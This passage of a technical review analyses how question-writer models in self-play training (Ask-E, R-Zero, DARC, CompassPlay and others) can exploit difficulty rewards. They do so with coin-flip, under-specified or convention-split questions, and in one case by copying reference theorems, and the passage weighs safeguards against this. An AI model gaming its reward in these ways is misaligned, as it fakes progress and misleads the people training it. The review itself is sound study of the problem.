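Lacking the rule matters more in training than it would in the benchmark, because training can reinforce whatever earns the reward. The rule's effect would also depend on the reward the writer received for a rejected question, which Pratt and colleagues did not need to decide. The table assumes that a rejected question earns −0.2, the same as one that is too hard, and that three keys vary independently.

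| Question | Average reward, one key | Average reward, three keys |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Sound problem that always splits the solvers, each key right 70% of the time | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Easy problem that everyone solves | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Convention split that always divides the solvers, fixed key | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule would remove the incentive to write coin-flip questions, but a hard, well-aimed problem would earn barely more than a trivial one. A model with 4 billion parameters will often be unsure of the answers to problems near the limit of its ability, so the rule could push the writer towards easy questions. If a rejected question earned zero instead, the hard problem would earn 0.34 and the coin flip 0.13. This would keep more of the incentive to write hard questions, but would also give random ones a small reward.

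Repeating the existing procedure three times would not help, because it generates the key at a temperature of zero and the three answers would be nearly identical. Pratt and colleagues would have to raise the temperature or use other models. Stronger models would defeat their aim of keeping outside knowledge out of the reward. They could instead use the solvers not taking part in a session, since none is stronger than the writer and they come from several model families. These solvers' answers might reveal some of the convention splits that the writer's own key cannot, but because the solvers are weaker, their answers would also differ more often on sound problems.

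## What has been observed in benchmarks and in training

Pratt and colleagues report that no question writer in Ask-E used coin flips or anything similar. In self-play, where training runs through many rounds, researchers have found many questions with missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. The two findings are compatible because Ask-E's checks detect random answers well but reveal little about ambiguous wording.

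### Scores with one key and with three

Pratt and colleagues published two sets of Ask-E scores in 2026. In May, the key was a single answer, and in August, three answers had to agree. The last two columns show how the writers missed the target in May.

| Question writer | Calibrated, one key | Calibrated, three keys | Too easy | Too hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 44.9% | 44% | 11% |
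| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.6% | 37.4% | 51% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8% | 37.2% | 47% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.1% | 27.2% | 63% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.6% | 25.2% | 71% | at most 3% |

The writers missed the difficulty target mainly by asking questions that were too easy, and the weaker writers did so most often. A writer that asked solvers to predict fair coin flips would make its questions too easy as often as too hard. The pattern in the table is what we would expect if the writers asked ordinary questions and underestimated the solvers.

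All five scores were lower in the August version, by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Requiring three keys cuts a fair coin's success rate from 50% to 12.5%, so the scores would have fallen much further if coin flips had contributed much to them. A drop of 0.9 points corresponds to coin-flip questions in about 2.4% of sessions. This estimate is loose because the August version also added a language model to check whether differently written answers are equivalent, which could have raised or lowered the scores.

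### What the rejection rate rules out

The number of rejected sessions gives a better limit on how many sessions could have been coin flips. The three key answers disagreed in at most 1% of any writer's sessions (19 out of 1,900). Three independent guesses at a fair coin disagree 75% of the time, so even if coin flips caused every rejection, they could account for only about 1.3% of a writer's sessions (1% divided by 0.75). One in eight of those would count as calibrated, which would add less than 0.2 points to the writer's score.

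This limit is calculated from the agreement rule and is not a figure from the paper. It depends on how evenly the key model guesses. The next table shows the same calculation for a key model that favours one of two answers, with solvers that disagree half the time.

| Key model's favourite answer | Questions rejected | Largest possible share of sessions | Largest possible addition to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
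| 50% of replies | 75% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| 85% | 38% | 2.6% | 0.8 points |
| 95% | 14% | 7% | 3 points |
| 99% | 3% | 34% | 16 points |
| 100% | 0% | no limit | no limit |

The limit stays low for a key model that favors one answer fairly strongly, such as GPT-4o, which picks heads in 85% of coin flips. It becomes useless when the key model almost always gives the same answer, as a model with a fixed convention does. A low rejection rate therefore does not show how many convention splits a writer produced.

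### Changing the key, the probing and the target

Pratt and colleagues also regraded every session with a single answer from Claude Opus 5, which belongs to a different model family from all the writers and solvers. No writer's score moved by more than 0.6 points, and the ranking stayed the same, so the scores don't depend on mistakes peculiar to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result also limits how common coin flips could have been. Grading with one key instead of three would raise their success rate by 37.5 points, so a 0.6-point rise in the score would correspond to coin flips in 1.6% of sessions, unless an opposite change hid a larger effect.

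Regrading is much less useful for detecting ambiguous questions. Suppose one solver says there are 4 natural numbers below 5 and the other says 5. If Gemini's key is 5 and Claude's is 4, changing the key reverses which solver is right, but the session counts as calibrated both times. When a question has three or more defensible answers, a new key can change a session from calibrated to too hard, or the reverse, but these changes can cancel out in the overall rate.

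Counting the sessions in which the new key reversed the winner would be more informative. A sound question has one right answer, so a reversal means one of the keys is wrong or the question has a second defensible answer. Pratt and colleagues could count reversals from the sessions they regraded, but they report only how often each outcome occurred.

Removing the probing rounds had a much larger effect, cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 16.3%. The questions it wrote without probing succeeded mostly with pairs that included one of the weakest solvers, and appear to have been sound but easy. If 18 of the 20 solvers answer a question correctly, it is too easy for 81% of the pairs and splits 19% of them, which is close to the 81.7% and 16.3% that Pratt and colleagues observed.

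A coin-flip question works equally well with or without probing, so such questions cannot explain why probing raised the score to 44.9%. The writer must have used what it learned about the two solvers. But it could have learned about their conventions as well as their abilities, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

Pratt and colleagues also tested whether writers adjust the difficulty of their questions to the solvers. They gave another solver, Qwen3.5-2B, two sets of questions. One was written for an easy target, between Qwen3-1.7B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the other for a hard target, between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3.5-2B failed substantially more often on the questions meant for the hard target when the strongest writers wrote them, but there was little or no difference with the weaker writers.

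This result shows that the strongest writers did not use the same kind of question for every pair, whether a coin flip or a problem of fixed difficulty. It is weaker evidence that their questions for the hard target required more skill, because Qwen3.5-2B could also have failed by following a different convention from the answer key.

None of these checks involves reading the questions, although a single word can decide whether a question is ambiguous. One question that Pratt and colleagues print as a success asks how many triangles with corners at the vertices of a regular 42-sided polygon have the polygon's centre strictly inside. The answer is 2,660. Without the word "strictly", a solver might also count the 840 right-angled triangles that have the centre on their longest side, and answer 3,500. Pratt and colleagues report no systematic review of the wording, but they have released records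 of the sessions, so other researchers could do one.

### Which solver wins

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 853 calibrated questions, and the weaker of the two solvers won 75 of them, or 8.8%. When one solver had fewer than 4 billion parameters and the other had more than 8 billion, the weaker solver won 9 of 288, or 3.1%. Pratt and colleagues conclude that the questions exposed consistent gaps in capability rather than "coin-flip noise".

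A comparison with 50% would be misleading, because Pratt and colleagues define the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers in the pair's own ten sessions. Sessions that are too easy or too hard add equally to both solvers' totals, so the weaker solver is the one that won fewer of the calibrated sessions.

A pair had 4.5 calibrated sessions on average. Suppose that a pair has five and that fair coin flips decide them all. The 32 equally likely sequences of winners divide as follows:

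| Final score | Sequences | Wins for the "weaker" solver |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 20 | 2 |

The "weaker" solver wins an average of (10 × 1 + 20 × 2)/32 = 1.56 of the five sessions, or 31%. With four sessions, the result is also 31%.

The observed 8.8% is far enough below 31% to show that guessing by the solvers did not decide most of the calibrated sessions, though it could have decided a minority. If coin flips decided 18% of the calibrated sessions in every pair, and the stronger solver won the rest, the weaker solver would win about 8.8%. If coin flips decided every calibrated session in some pairs and none in the others, they could account for up to 28% of the total. In the pairs with a large difference in size, the corresponding figure is about 10%. These limits are looser than the one from the rejection rate, but they hold even if the key model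 always gives the same answer, because they depend only on whether the solvers guess.

This test would not detect questions that split solvers by convention. If a writer found that two solvers disagreed on whether 0 is a natural number, and used that difference in all ten sessions, the solver that shared the answer key's convention would win every time. Those wins would make it count as the stronger solver, and the weaker solver's share of wins would be zero.

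### Training on Ask-E

There is less evidence from training. Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B for 200 steps to write questions, in three runs with different random seeds. The share of calibrated questions rose in all three. They then tested whether the model had also become better at answering competition problems, although the training had never rewarded it for answering correctly.

| Test | Problems | At least one of 8 attempts correct, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
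|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 87.8% → 90.0% | 68.1% → 67.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 83.3% → 83.3% | 54.2% → 57.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 70.0% → 72.2% | 45.0% → 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 70.3% → 71.3% | 43.9% → 44.9% |

Across all 550 problems, average accuracy rose by 1.1 points, with gains of 0.7 to 1.4 points in the three runs. Pratt and colleagues argue that this consistency shows the improvement is real. However, they compare all three runs with the same measurement of the untrained model, so if that measurement was low by chance, every run would look better. With eight attempts at each problem, its standard error is at most 0.75 points. The gain is probably real but small.

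The one-point gain in mathematics is also mild evidence that training did not collapse into coin-flip questions. A model that spent most of its training asking for random answers would be unlikely to improve at mathematics, though a minority of such questions might not prevent a gain this small. Pratt and colleagues do not report a control run with a different reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from targeting the right difficulty.

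The low rejection rate in the benchmark is not evidence that random or ambiguous questions were rare in these runs, because training used a single answer as the key. The share of calibrated questions rose, but a writer could raise it either by aiming better at the target difficulty or by finding questions that solvers answer differently for other reasons. Running the trained model through the benchmark with three keys would help to distinguish these explanations, but Pratt and colleagues do not report a score for it.

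The runs may also have been too short for a problem to appear, since the Lean theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment declined late.

### Falling label accuracy in self-play

Researchers have observed that the answer keys in self-play systems become less accurate over more rounds of training. According to *Beyond Uncertainty*, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. The solver's performance began to decline after the third round.

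Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, observed a similar fall when people checked the answers. Their system, DiagEvo, uses R-Zero's reward for the question writer and adds a memory of the solver's past errors to guide the writer's next questions. After each round, they collected 200 questions, had a stronger model propose reference answers, and had people verify and correct them. In a version without the memory, the accuracy of the solver's majority answers fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

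The memory raised accuracy on the same fifth-round questions to 72%. A stricter filter, which drops training questions whose two most common answers have similar numbers of votes, raised it further to 75%. This suggests that questions with two competing answers caused some of the damage, but those questions weren't necessarily ambiguous, because a difficult problem with one tempting mistake also produces two competing answers.

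Majority answers can become less accurate simply because the questions become harder. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that self-play can make questions harder even when running code determines the answers. It sampled 800 tasks from different stages of Absolute Zero's training and gave each one to two models, eight times per model. Tasks from later in training were harder and drew longer responses. Ambiguous answers are unlikely to explain the added difficulty, since each program had passed a check for repeatable output.

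In the DiagEvo experiments, a fixed solver also made more errors on later questions. Without the memory, the average question grew from 45.6 to 168.9 words. Wei, Ding and colleagues give an example in which the writer adds story text but no new constraints. With the memory, questions stayed near 73 words after the second round and still became harder for the fixed solver. But the solver's errors could come from unclear questions as well as difficult ones.

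Other evidence suggests that rising difficulty is not the whole explanation. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, reran R-Zero and used a DeepSeek model to supply reference answers. The fourth-round questions were easier for every solver than the third-round questions, and the fifth-round questions were harder again, so difficulty did not rise steadily. On average, solvers correctly answered about 44% of the questions from their own round's writer, with no sign of settling at the intended 50%.

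Fan and colleagues attribute this instability to the way the two models train each other. In their simplified model, a solver's chance of success follows the two-parameter formula from test design, with every question's discrimination fixed at 1. The writer's reward is highest when a question's difficulty equals the solver's ability. For example, suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the writer's questions have a difficulty of 0.3. The solver succeeds 43% of the time, so the reward pushes the writer towards easier questions. If the solver's ability then rises to 1, it succeeds on the same questions about 67% of the time, and the writer should have made them harder.

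Every question in this model is sound, so self-play can become unstable even without ambiguous questions. Label accuracy alone cannot show how much ambiguity contributes to the decline, because marking a label right or wrong assumes the question has a right answer.

### Counting invalid questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Questioning the Questions*, where they audited R-Zero's questions. They drew 200 questions at random from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge whether each was valid. A question was invalid if it had ambiguous definitions, missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

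R-Zero's filter made matters worse. Among the fifth-round questions that passed it, only 27.64% were valid. From the shares before and after filtering, we can calculate that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one:

(72.36/27.64) ÷ (60.5/39.5) = 1.7.

This is the selection effect that a difficulty target can create, measured in a working system.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the invalid questions harmed the solver. They built two training sets of 1,273 questions, of which 766 were valid and appeared in both. The other 507 were invalid in one set. In the other set, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, with instructions to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible. Training on the two sets gave similar results at first, but the results then diverged. The final averages on seven mathematics benchmarks were

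- 46.17 for the untrained model,
- 46.54 after training on the original questions,
- 49.91 after training on the repaired ones.

Training on a set with 40% invalid questions therefore brought almost no benefit. This experiment is the best evidence so far that faulty questions, and not only difficulty, contribute to the decline. The comparison is imperfect because a much stronger model rewrote the questions and may have improved them in other ways.

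A model made the audit's judgements, so the audit may have missed some questions whose answers depend on a choice of convention if the model shared the writer's assumption about which one to use. The totals also combine ambiguous questions with contradictory ones, which may have no answer.

We also don't know whether the writer learned to produce invalid questions because they earned more reward. R-Zero's reward would favour them if solvers disagreed about them more often, but longer and more elaborate questions also leave more room for mistakes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training one writer on the difficulty reward and another on an unrelated reward, then counting the invalid questions from each.

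Some evidence suggests that question writers do learn from such rewards. When Wei, Ding and colleagues left DiagEvo's question writer untrained, the solver's average in mathematics fell by 3.8 points, compared with the 1.4 points that Zhao and colleagues found in Absolute Zero. This larger effect weakens the argument that writers learn too little from their reward to exploit it.

Besides invalid questions, R-Zero generated repetitive ones. Li and colleagues grouped 200 filtered questions from the fifth round by their underlying mathematical task, and the three largest groups made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so it split the largest group into 22 clusters and penalized each as if it were small. This resembles the tunnel-vision strategy, in which a writer keeps producing one narrow kind of problem.

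The combined damage grew with longer training. R-Zero's average peaked at 49.10 in the third round, and after ten rounds it was 11.57 points below the untrained model. The decline was much smaller in the DiagEvo experiments, where the average of the solver trained with the stricter filter but without the memory peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh.

### Rewarding disagreement between models

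*Beyond Uncertainty* supplements R-Zero's reward with one for disagreement among three solvers. This increases the reward for questions that split solvers by convention. Two of the solvers are the same model at different sampling temperatures, and the third is a Llama model. Each answers a question ten times, and the system compares each solver's most common answer. The disagreement score is 0 if all three match, about 0.58 if two match, and 1 if all three differ.

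The average score rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over eight batches of training, so the solvers disagreed more, possibly because the writer became better at making them disagree. An average of 0.72 requires the three solvers to have given three different answers to at least about a third of the questions. On those questions, the two copies of the same model disagreed with each other, which a fixed convention would not normally cause. Guessing or great difficulty is a more likely cause. Convention splits could still be common among the questions on which only the Llama model differed.

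The solver trained on these questions scored 1.34 points higher on average on competition mathematics, but 0.60 points lower on simpler word problems. The gain suggests that many of the questions were useful. However, the comparison model had not had the additional round of training, and *Beyond Uncertainty* does not count how many of the new questions were ambiguous.

### Faulty tests written by people

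Human-written benchmarks can have similar faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks on which Self-play SWE-RL showed gains. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The low solve rates on these problems looked like difficulty but were partly caused by the tests. Flawed tests may be much less common among the problems OpenAI didn't examine, since it selected those with many failures.

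## Other ways to keep unanswerable questions out

Key agreement tests a question after the writer has finished it, and it works badly when every key follows the same convention. Researchers have also tried having the writer or a second model examine the question earlier, and changing the writer's reward later. They judged these measures mainly by benchmark scores, not by counting random or ambiguous questions, so we have to infer from each design how well it would stop such questions.

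Three earlier examples are useful tests: the coin flip, the fence question that doesn't say whether the fence is straight (11 posts) or closed (10 posts), and the question of how many natural numbers are below 5, which is 4 or 5 depending on whether 0 counts as one.

### Having the writer answer first

In Ask-E, the writer must solve its candidate question in a private draft before posing it. Solving the question first can expose one that asks for the result of a coin flip, because no reasoning leads to heads or tails. It can also expose a contradiction that is easy to miss while writing the question, such as a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 7.

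However, the writer is only instructed to produce the draft. The software compares the solvers' answers with the key and ignores the writer's private text, so a writer could put "the coin lands heads" in the draft without penalty. Pratt and colleagues tested the key, the probing and the target, but they didn't compare writers with and without a draft, so their tests don't show how much it contributes.

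A draft is also a weak check for ambiguity, because it follows only one reading of the question. Telling the writer to look for a second defensible answer would address this more directly. That might work for the fence question, since most models can presumably identify both shapes, but a writer that has always counted zero as a natural number may not check the other convention.

### Asking a judge about the question

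A judge model can look for faults that the writer missed. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to write questions, answer them, and judge both the questions and the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Questions that are unsolvable, self-contradictory or contrary to common sense should score 1 to 3, reasonable but ambiguous questions 4 to 7, and clear ones 8 to 10.

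The system converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and adds a question to the training pool only if its score is at least 0.7. If it converts them by dividing by ten, a question at the top of the ambiguous band barely passes.

When trained with the filter, the model averaged 59.87 on 22 benchmarks, up from 55.33 before training. Without the filter, it averaged 56.15, so most of the gain disappeared. Based on our calculations from the printed scores, removing the filter lowered the average by 1.0 point on the 14 benchmarks related to the system's seed questions and by 8.4 points on the other eight.

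This loss measures more than the harm from ambiguity. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the filter also removes malformed output, such as a leftover placeholder where the question should be.

They argue that a difficulty reward on its own could encourage the writer to produce unsolvable questions or ambiguous contexts. Their own reward reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. The writer earns the average of three scores: the question's quality, its format, and its difficulty, which is 1 minus the judge's mean score for the solver's answers. Three constructed examples, all with a perfect format score, show how these combine:

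| Question | Quality | Mean score of the answers | Writer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.70 |
| Clear and fairly easy | 0.9 | 0.8 | (0.9 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.70 |
| Clear and hard | 0.9 | 0.3 | (0.9 + 0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.87 |

The writer gets the highest reward for a clear, hard question, but if it can't produce one, it gets the same reward for an unsolvable question as for an easy one. It receives this reward even if the filter then rejects the question, so the filter does more to protect the solver's training data than to correct the writer.

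Such a judge should easily recognise a coin flip. The fence question is harder, because the judge has to realise that the fence could form a loop. The judge is likely to miss a convention split, since the writer, solver and judge share the same weights. A model that always counts zero will write the question, answer 5 and rate the question as clear.

Training does little to correct this blind spot, because the judge is rewarded only for printing its score in the right format. Leaving the judge role untrained still lowered the average by 2.63 points, perhaps because software could read fewer of the judge's scores.

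A judge with different weights would share fewer of the writer's assumptions, but it would still have to be very accurate if faulty questions were common. In Li and colleagues' audit of R-Zero, 72% of the fifth-round questions that passed the difficulty filter were invalid. If a judge caught 80% of those and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones, more than a third of the remaining questions would still be invalid, and their faults would tend to be the hardest to see.

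### Judging answers instead of questions

A judge that only scores answers gives much less protection. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play mostly to open-ended requests, such as writing an email or planning a trip. Its judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama, while the writer and solver in the main experiments are Qwen3 models. The writer's reward is 1 minus the average score of the solver's answers, minus a penalty for repetition. The only check on the question itself is of its format, so a contradictory request that no answer could satisfy might get close to the maximum reward.

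The system limits the harm to the solver by training it on the questions whose answers received the most widely spread scores. A coin-flip answer can't match an answer key by luck because there isn't one, so if the judge rates "heads" and "tails" equally, the scores barely differ and the system drops the question. A solver that always answers 4 when asked how many natural numbers are below 5 will also get similar scores each time. But if the judge prefers 5, those scores will be low, and the writer will earn a high reward only because the solver and judge differ on whether 0 is a natural number.

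Chu and colleagues also train the judge, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, used to check these pairs, preferred the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of these early labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round on, it preferred the assembled answer more than half the time.

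Despite this, training the judge helped. Freezing it lowered the final average by 1.66 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 4.44 points on open-ended ones. These results suggest the judge became better at comparing answers, which it can do without learning to recognise a question that has no answer.

### Taking the answer from a document

If an answer already appears in a document, neither the solver nor the key model can have invented it. SPICE relies on this idea and shows the document to the writer but not to the solver. However, it accepts any question in the right format as valid, and its reward does not depend on whether the document contains the answer, so a writer could ask for the result of a coin flip and give "heads" as the key.

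Documents can support good questions. Liu and colleagues print two that their writer composed from the same passage about the solar system. Early in training it asked for the diameter of the Moon, which a solver either remembers or doesn't. Later it described a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. It gave the moon's diameter and distance, said that the star was the same size as the Sun, and asked for the distance to the star. A solver that remembers the Sun's diameter can work this out:

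374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149.7 million km,

which is close to one of the four options. The later question therefore tests reasoning as well as memory. The difficulty reward doesn't register this advantage, because a solver could answer either kind of question correctly half the time.

Training with documents reached an average of 43.9%, compared with 40.7% without them. Better answer keys may explain part of the difference, but documents also give the writer new facts and more varied subjects.

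Fan and colleagues check the questions more carefully in DARC. A judge model first decides whether each question draws on the document, and the writer receives −1 if it does not. A solver that can read the document then answers each question eight times, and its most frequent answer becomes the key. Questions on which the eight answers agree too little are left out of the solver's training set. The solver then learns to answer the remaining questions without the document.

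This is a form of key agreement in which the document may supply an assumption missing from the question. If the document describes a fence around a field, every answer written with it will be 10 and the question will pass, but a solver that sees only the question must still guess the fence's shape. The check confirms only that the document settles the answer. Similarly, a textbook that counts zero as a natural number would produce a unanimous key of 5, and solvers using the other convention would be marked wrong every time.

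DARC's writer aims for a stated solve rate t of 80%, 50% or 20%, and a question with a measured solve rate s scores 1 − abs(s − t). A question about an obscure fact from the document can meet the lower two targets if the solver guesses, with two options for 50% or five for 20%. With eight attempts, a two-option question answered by guessing would score 0.86 on average at the 50% target, the same as a sound question that the solver gets right half the time.

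Every solver Fan and colleagues tested became less accurate as the questions went from easy to hard. This suggests that the difficulty levels apply to more than one solver, but accuracy would fall in the same order if the solvers were guessing and the harder questions had more options.

The document improved the answer keys only slightly. Replacing these keys with ordinary majority votes lowered the average score from 66.7 to 65.0 in mathematics and from 34.1 to 33.6 in general reasoning. Fan and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy with and without the document. Among questions where the two differed, Qwen3-4B-Base did better with the document on 50.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 53.9%. For documents longer than 5,000 tokens, these figures fell to 39.2% and 48.7%, so long documents hurt more often than they helped.

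### Paying less for questions that are too hard

The writer's reward can also discourage faulty questions without identifying them. In Ask-E training, the writer gets −0.2 for a question that is too hard and +0.2 for one that is too easy. Pratt and colleagues suspect that unclear questions tend to be too hard, and if so, these rewards may discourage them.

We can calculate how much this asymmetry helps when the solvers and the key model guess independently among k equally likely answers. The probabilities are 2(k − 1)/k² for a calibrated question, 1/k² for one that is too easy and (k − 1)²/k² for one that is too hard. The average reward, before any bonus or penalty, is therefore

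[2(k − 1) + 0.2 − 0.2(k − 1)²] / k².

The table compares it with a symmetric reward that gives +0.2 for both kinds of miss.

| Equally likely answers | Average reward, symmetric | Average reward in Ask-E |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.28 | −0.09 |

A question that solvers can only answer by guessing among five answers earns the same as one that everybody solves, and a guess among more than five earns less. The asymmetry therefore discourages questions whose answers scatter widely. It discourages coin-flip questions much less, because they are too hard only a quarter of the time. It has no effect when two conventions give different answers and the solvers split between them, because one solver always matches the key.

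A larger penalty for questions that are too hard could deter coin flips, but it would also deter ambitious questions. For a coin flip to score lower on average than an easy question, a question that is too hard would have to score less than −1.4. Suppose a writer's questions are always either calibrated or too hard. If the ones that are too hard score −0.2, the writer does better than it would with easy questions as long as it hits the target more than a third of the time. If they score −1.4, it has to hit the target more than two thirds of the time, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro managed only 44.9% in the benchmark.

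### Paying for disagreement between solvers

*Beyond Uncertainty*, published in August 2026, addresses a different weakness. A reward based on one solver disappears when that solver always gives the same answer, even if the answer is wrong. *Beyond Uncertainty* therefore adds a reward for disagreement among its three solvers, two copies of a Qwen model and one Llama model. The writer earns

min(p, 1 − p) + ½·D,

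less a penalty for repetition. Here p is the share of the most common answer among the solvers' 30 attempts, and D is the disagreement score, the entropy of their three favourite answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows the results of this formula for four constructed questions. For comparison, the middle column shows min(p, 1 − p) for ten answers from the Qwen model alone.

| Question | One solver | Three solvers |
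|---|---|---|
| Every solver always gives the same answer | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flip | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Qwen is always right, and Llama always makes the same mistake | 0 | 0.62 |
| Qwen always follows one convention and Llama another | 0 | 0.62 |

The added term has the effect intended in *Beyond Uncertainty*, because the writer is now rewarded for a real gap between the models. But it gets the same reward for a convention split, which earned nothing before, because entropy measures how the answers divide, and they divide the same way in both cases. The added term also raises the reward for a coin flip.

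The disagreement score rose from 0.609 to 0.718 during training, but the writer could have raised it by learning where Qwen and Llama follow different conventions. The solver's 1.34-point gain on competition mathematics is therefore stronger evidence that the questions were useful.

Convention splits may harm the solver less than this suggests. If the training filter works as it does in R-Zero, it discards questions that the solver always answers the same way. Questions that split Qwen and Llama by convention would then be wasted work for the writer, but would not teach the Qwen solver anything false. Coin-flip questions would usually pass the filter, because the solver's answers to them vary.

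Running three solvers also roughly triples the total GPU time. Key agreement uses a similar comparison for the opposite purpose, rejecting a question when the models that supply the key disagree. The two could work together if the writer earned a reward when weaker models disagreed, but only after strong models had agreed on the key.

### Paying for what the solver learns

A difficulty reward uses difficulty as a proxy for how useful a question will be for training. A more direct reward would measure how much the solver improves. Sundaram and colleagues (2026) proposed such a reward in SOAR, a method that *CompassPlay* describes and reimplements. SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of generated problems, tests the copy on separate reference problems, and then discards it. Every problem in the group receives the copy's gain in accuracy as its reward.

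Under this reward, a question about a coin flip should earn nothing on average. Training on an answer key of heads makes the solver slightly more likely to answer heads, and training on a key of tails reverses the change. If the keys are fair and independent, these changes cancel out. If the keys favor heads, the solver may learn a lasting preference for heads, but this would not help it solve reference math problems.

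An under-specified question may teach the solver to prefer one reading, which is just as unlikely to help. A question whose answer depends on a convention teaches the solver the answer key's convention. That could earn a reward if the reference problems follow the same convention, in which case the solver has learned something useful. Learning-progress rewards are unusual in valuing a convention by whether it helps on other problems.

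An average reward of zero deters the writer from asking random questions only if its ordinary questions earn more. If most groups of problems make the solver slightly worse, a group of coin flips that does no harm will score above average.

The larger practical difficulty is noise. The reimplementation of SOAR compares four groups of 64 problems at each step, with four training runs per group. It tests each run on 92 reference problems drawn from a pool that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts. Suppose the solver now has a 5% chance on each problem and gives one answer to each. The standard error of a single test is

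√(0.05 × 0.95 / 92) ≈ 2.3 percentage points,

or about 1.1 points for the average of four runs. A group that truly raised accuracy by one point would then score below a group of coin flips about a quarter of the time.

Sharing the reward across a group creates another problem, because one coin-flip question among 63 good ones earns as much as the rest. The writer loses only the small amount that a better question would have added to the shared reward.

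Measuring improvement this way also takes a lot of compute. Each step of the reimplementation needed 16 training runs and 17 tests, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. Absolute Zero's difficulty reward needed 71 GPU-hours for 200 steps. The SOAR run ended at 42.2% on coding, below the 46.6% the model scored before training. This is weak evidence against the method, because *CompassPlay* reports only one run and lists five departures from the original procedure.

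### Predicting improvement from gradients

CompassPlay, the method that *CompassPlay* introduced in September 2026, estimates the improvement without training a copy. A *gradient* gives the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters would alter its error most. Let g be the gradient of the solver's error on a generated task with a verified answer, and h the gradient of its error on reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the reference error by approximately η·⟨g, h⟩, where ⟨g, h⟩ is the inner product. CompassPlay rewards the cosine of the angle between them,

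cos(g, h) = ⟨g, h⟩ / (|g|·|h|),

which is 1 when the two directions coincide and −1 when they are opposite. Each task receives its own score, so one coin flip cannot share the reward of 63 good problems.

For a fair coin, the average reward is zero by a short argument. Let q be the probability that the solver answers heads. The probabilities of heads and tails always sum to 1, so

q·∇log q + (1 − q)·∇log(1 − q) = 0.

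When q = ½, the gradients for the two answers are exact opposites. If the cosine is c when the key is heads, it is −c when the key is tails, so the cosine averages zero if the key is equally likely to be either.

The argument is weaker for a biased coin. If the solver and the key both favour heads 85% of the time, and the cosine is c for heads and −c for tails, the average cosine is 0.85c − 0.15c = 0.7c, which may not be zero. The gradient for tails is longer, which would bring the average inner product back to zero, but the cosine ignores length. In practice c should be small, because preferring heads has little to do with solving mathematics problems. The argument also covers only the answer itself, and the standard wording around it could still align with the reference solutions.

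*CompassPlay* does not test these cases. Its coding tasks follow Absolute Zero's design, whose determinism check already excludes many random programs. On ordinary tasks, the reward raised average accuracy by 1.50 points on coding and 2.65 points on mathematics compared with the difficulty reward, with three runs of each method. The reported variation between runs implies standard errors of about 0.4 and 1.8 points for these differences, so the coding gain is fairly reliable, but the mathematics gain could be due to chance.

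Computing the gradients made each training step about 37% slower. The difficulty reward was ahead of CompassPlay on both coding and mathematics with a budget of 40 GPU-hours, but with 69 GPU-hours CompassPlay led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

The writer can also exploit this reward by copying. When CompassPlay used proofs of known theorems as its reference, the writer could see the theorem on which its score depended and learned to copy it, often changing only the names. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept that share below 0.5% from round 60 onward. The copies were sound theorems with valid proofs, so no check for random or ambiguous questions would have caught them.

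### The safeguards compared

The assessments in this table are inferences from how each safeguard works, not experimental results. Key agreement is included for comparison.

| Safeguard | Coin flip | Under-specified question | Convention split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer drafts an answer first (Ask-E) | Can expose it, but the writer may ignore the problem | Helps if the writer notices a second reading | Little help |
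| Judge rates the question (Multi-Agent Evolve) | Should catch it | Helps if the judge notices a second reading | Likely to miss it if judge and writer share a convention |
| Judge rates only the answers (J-Zero) | Keeps it out of solver training if both sides score alike | Depends on which reading the judge prefers | Can reward the writer if the judge and solver differ |
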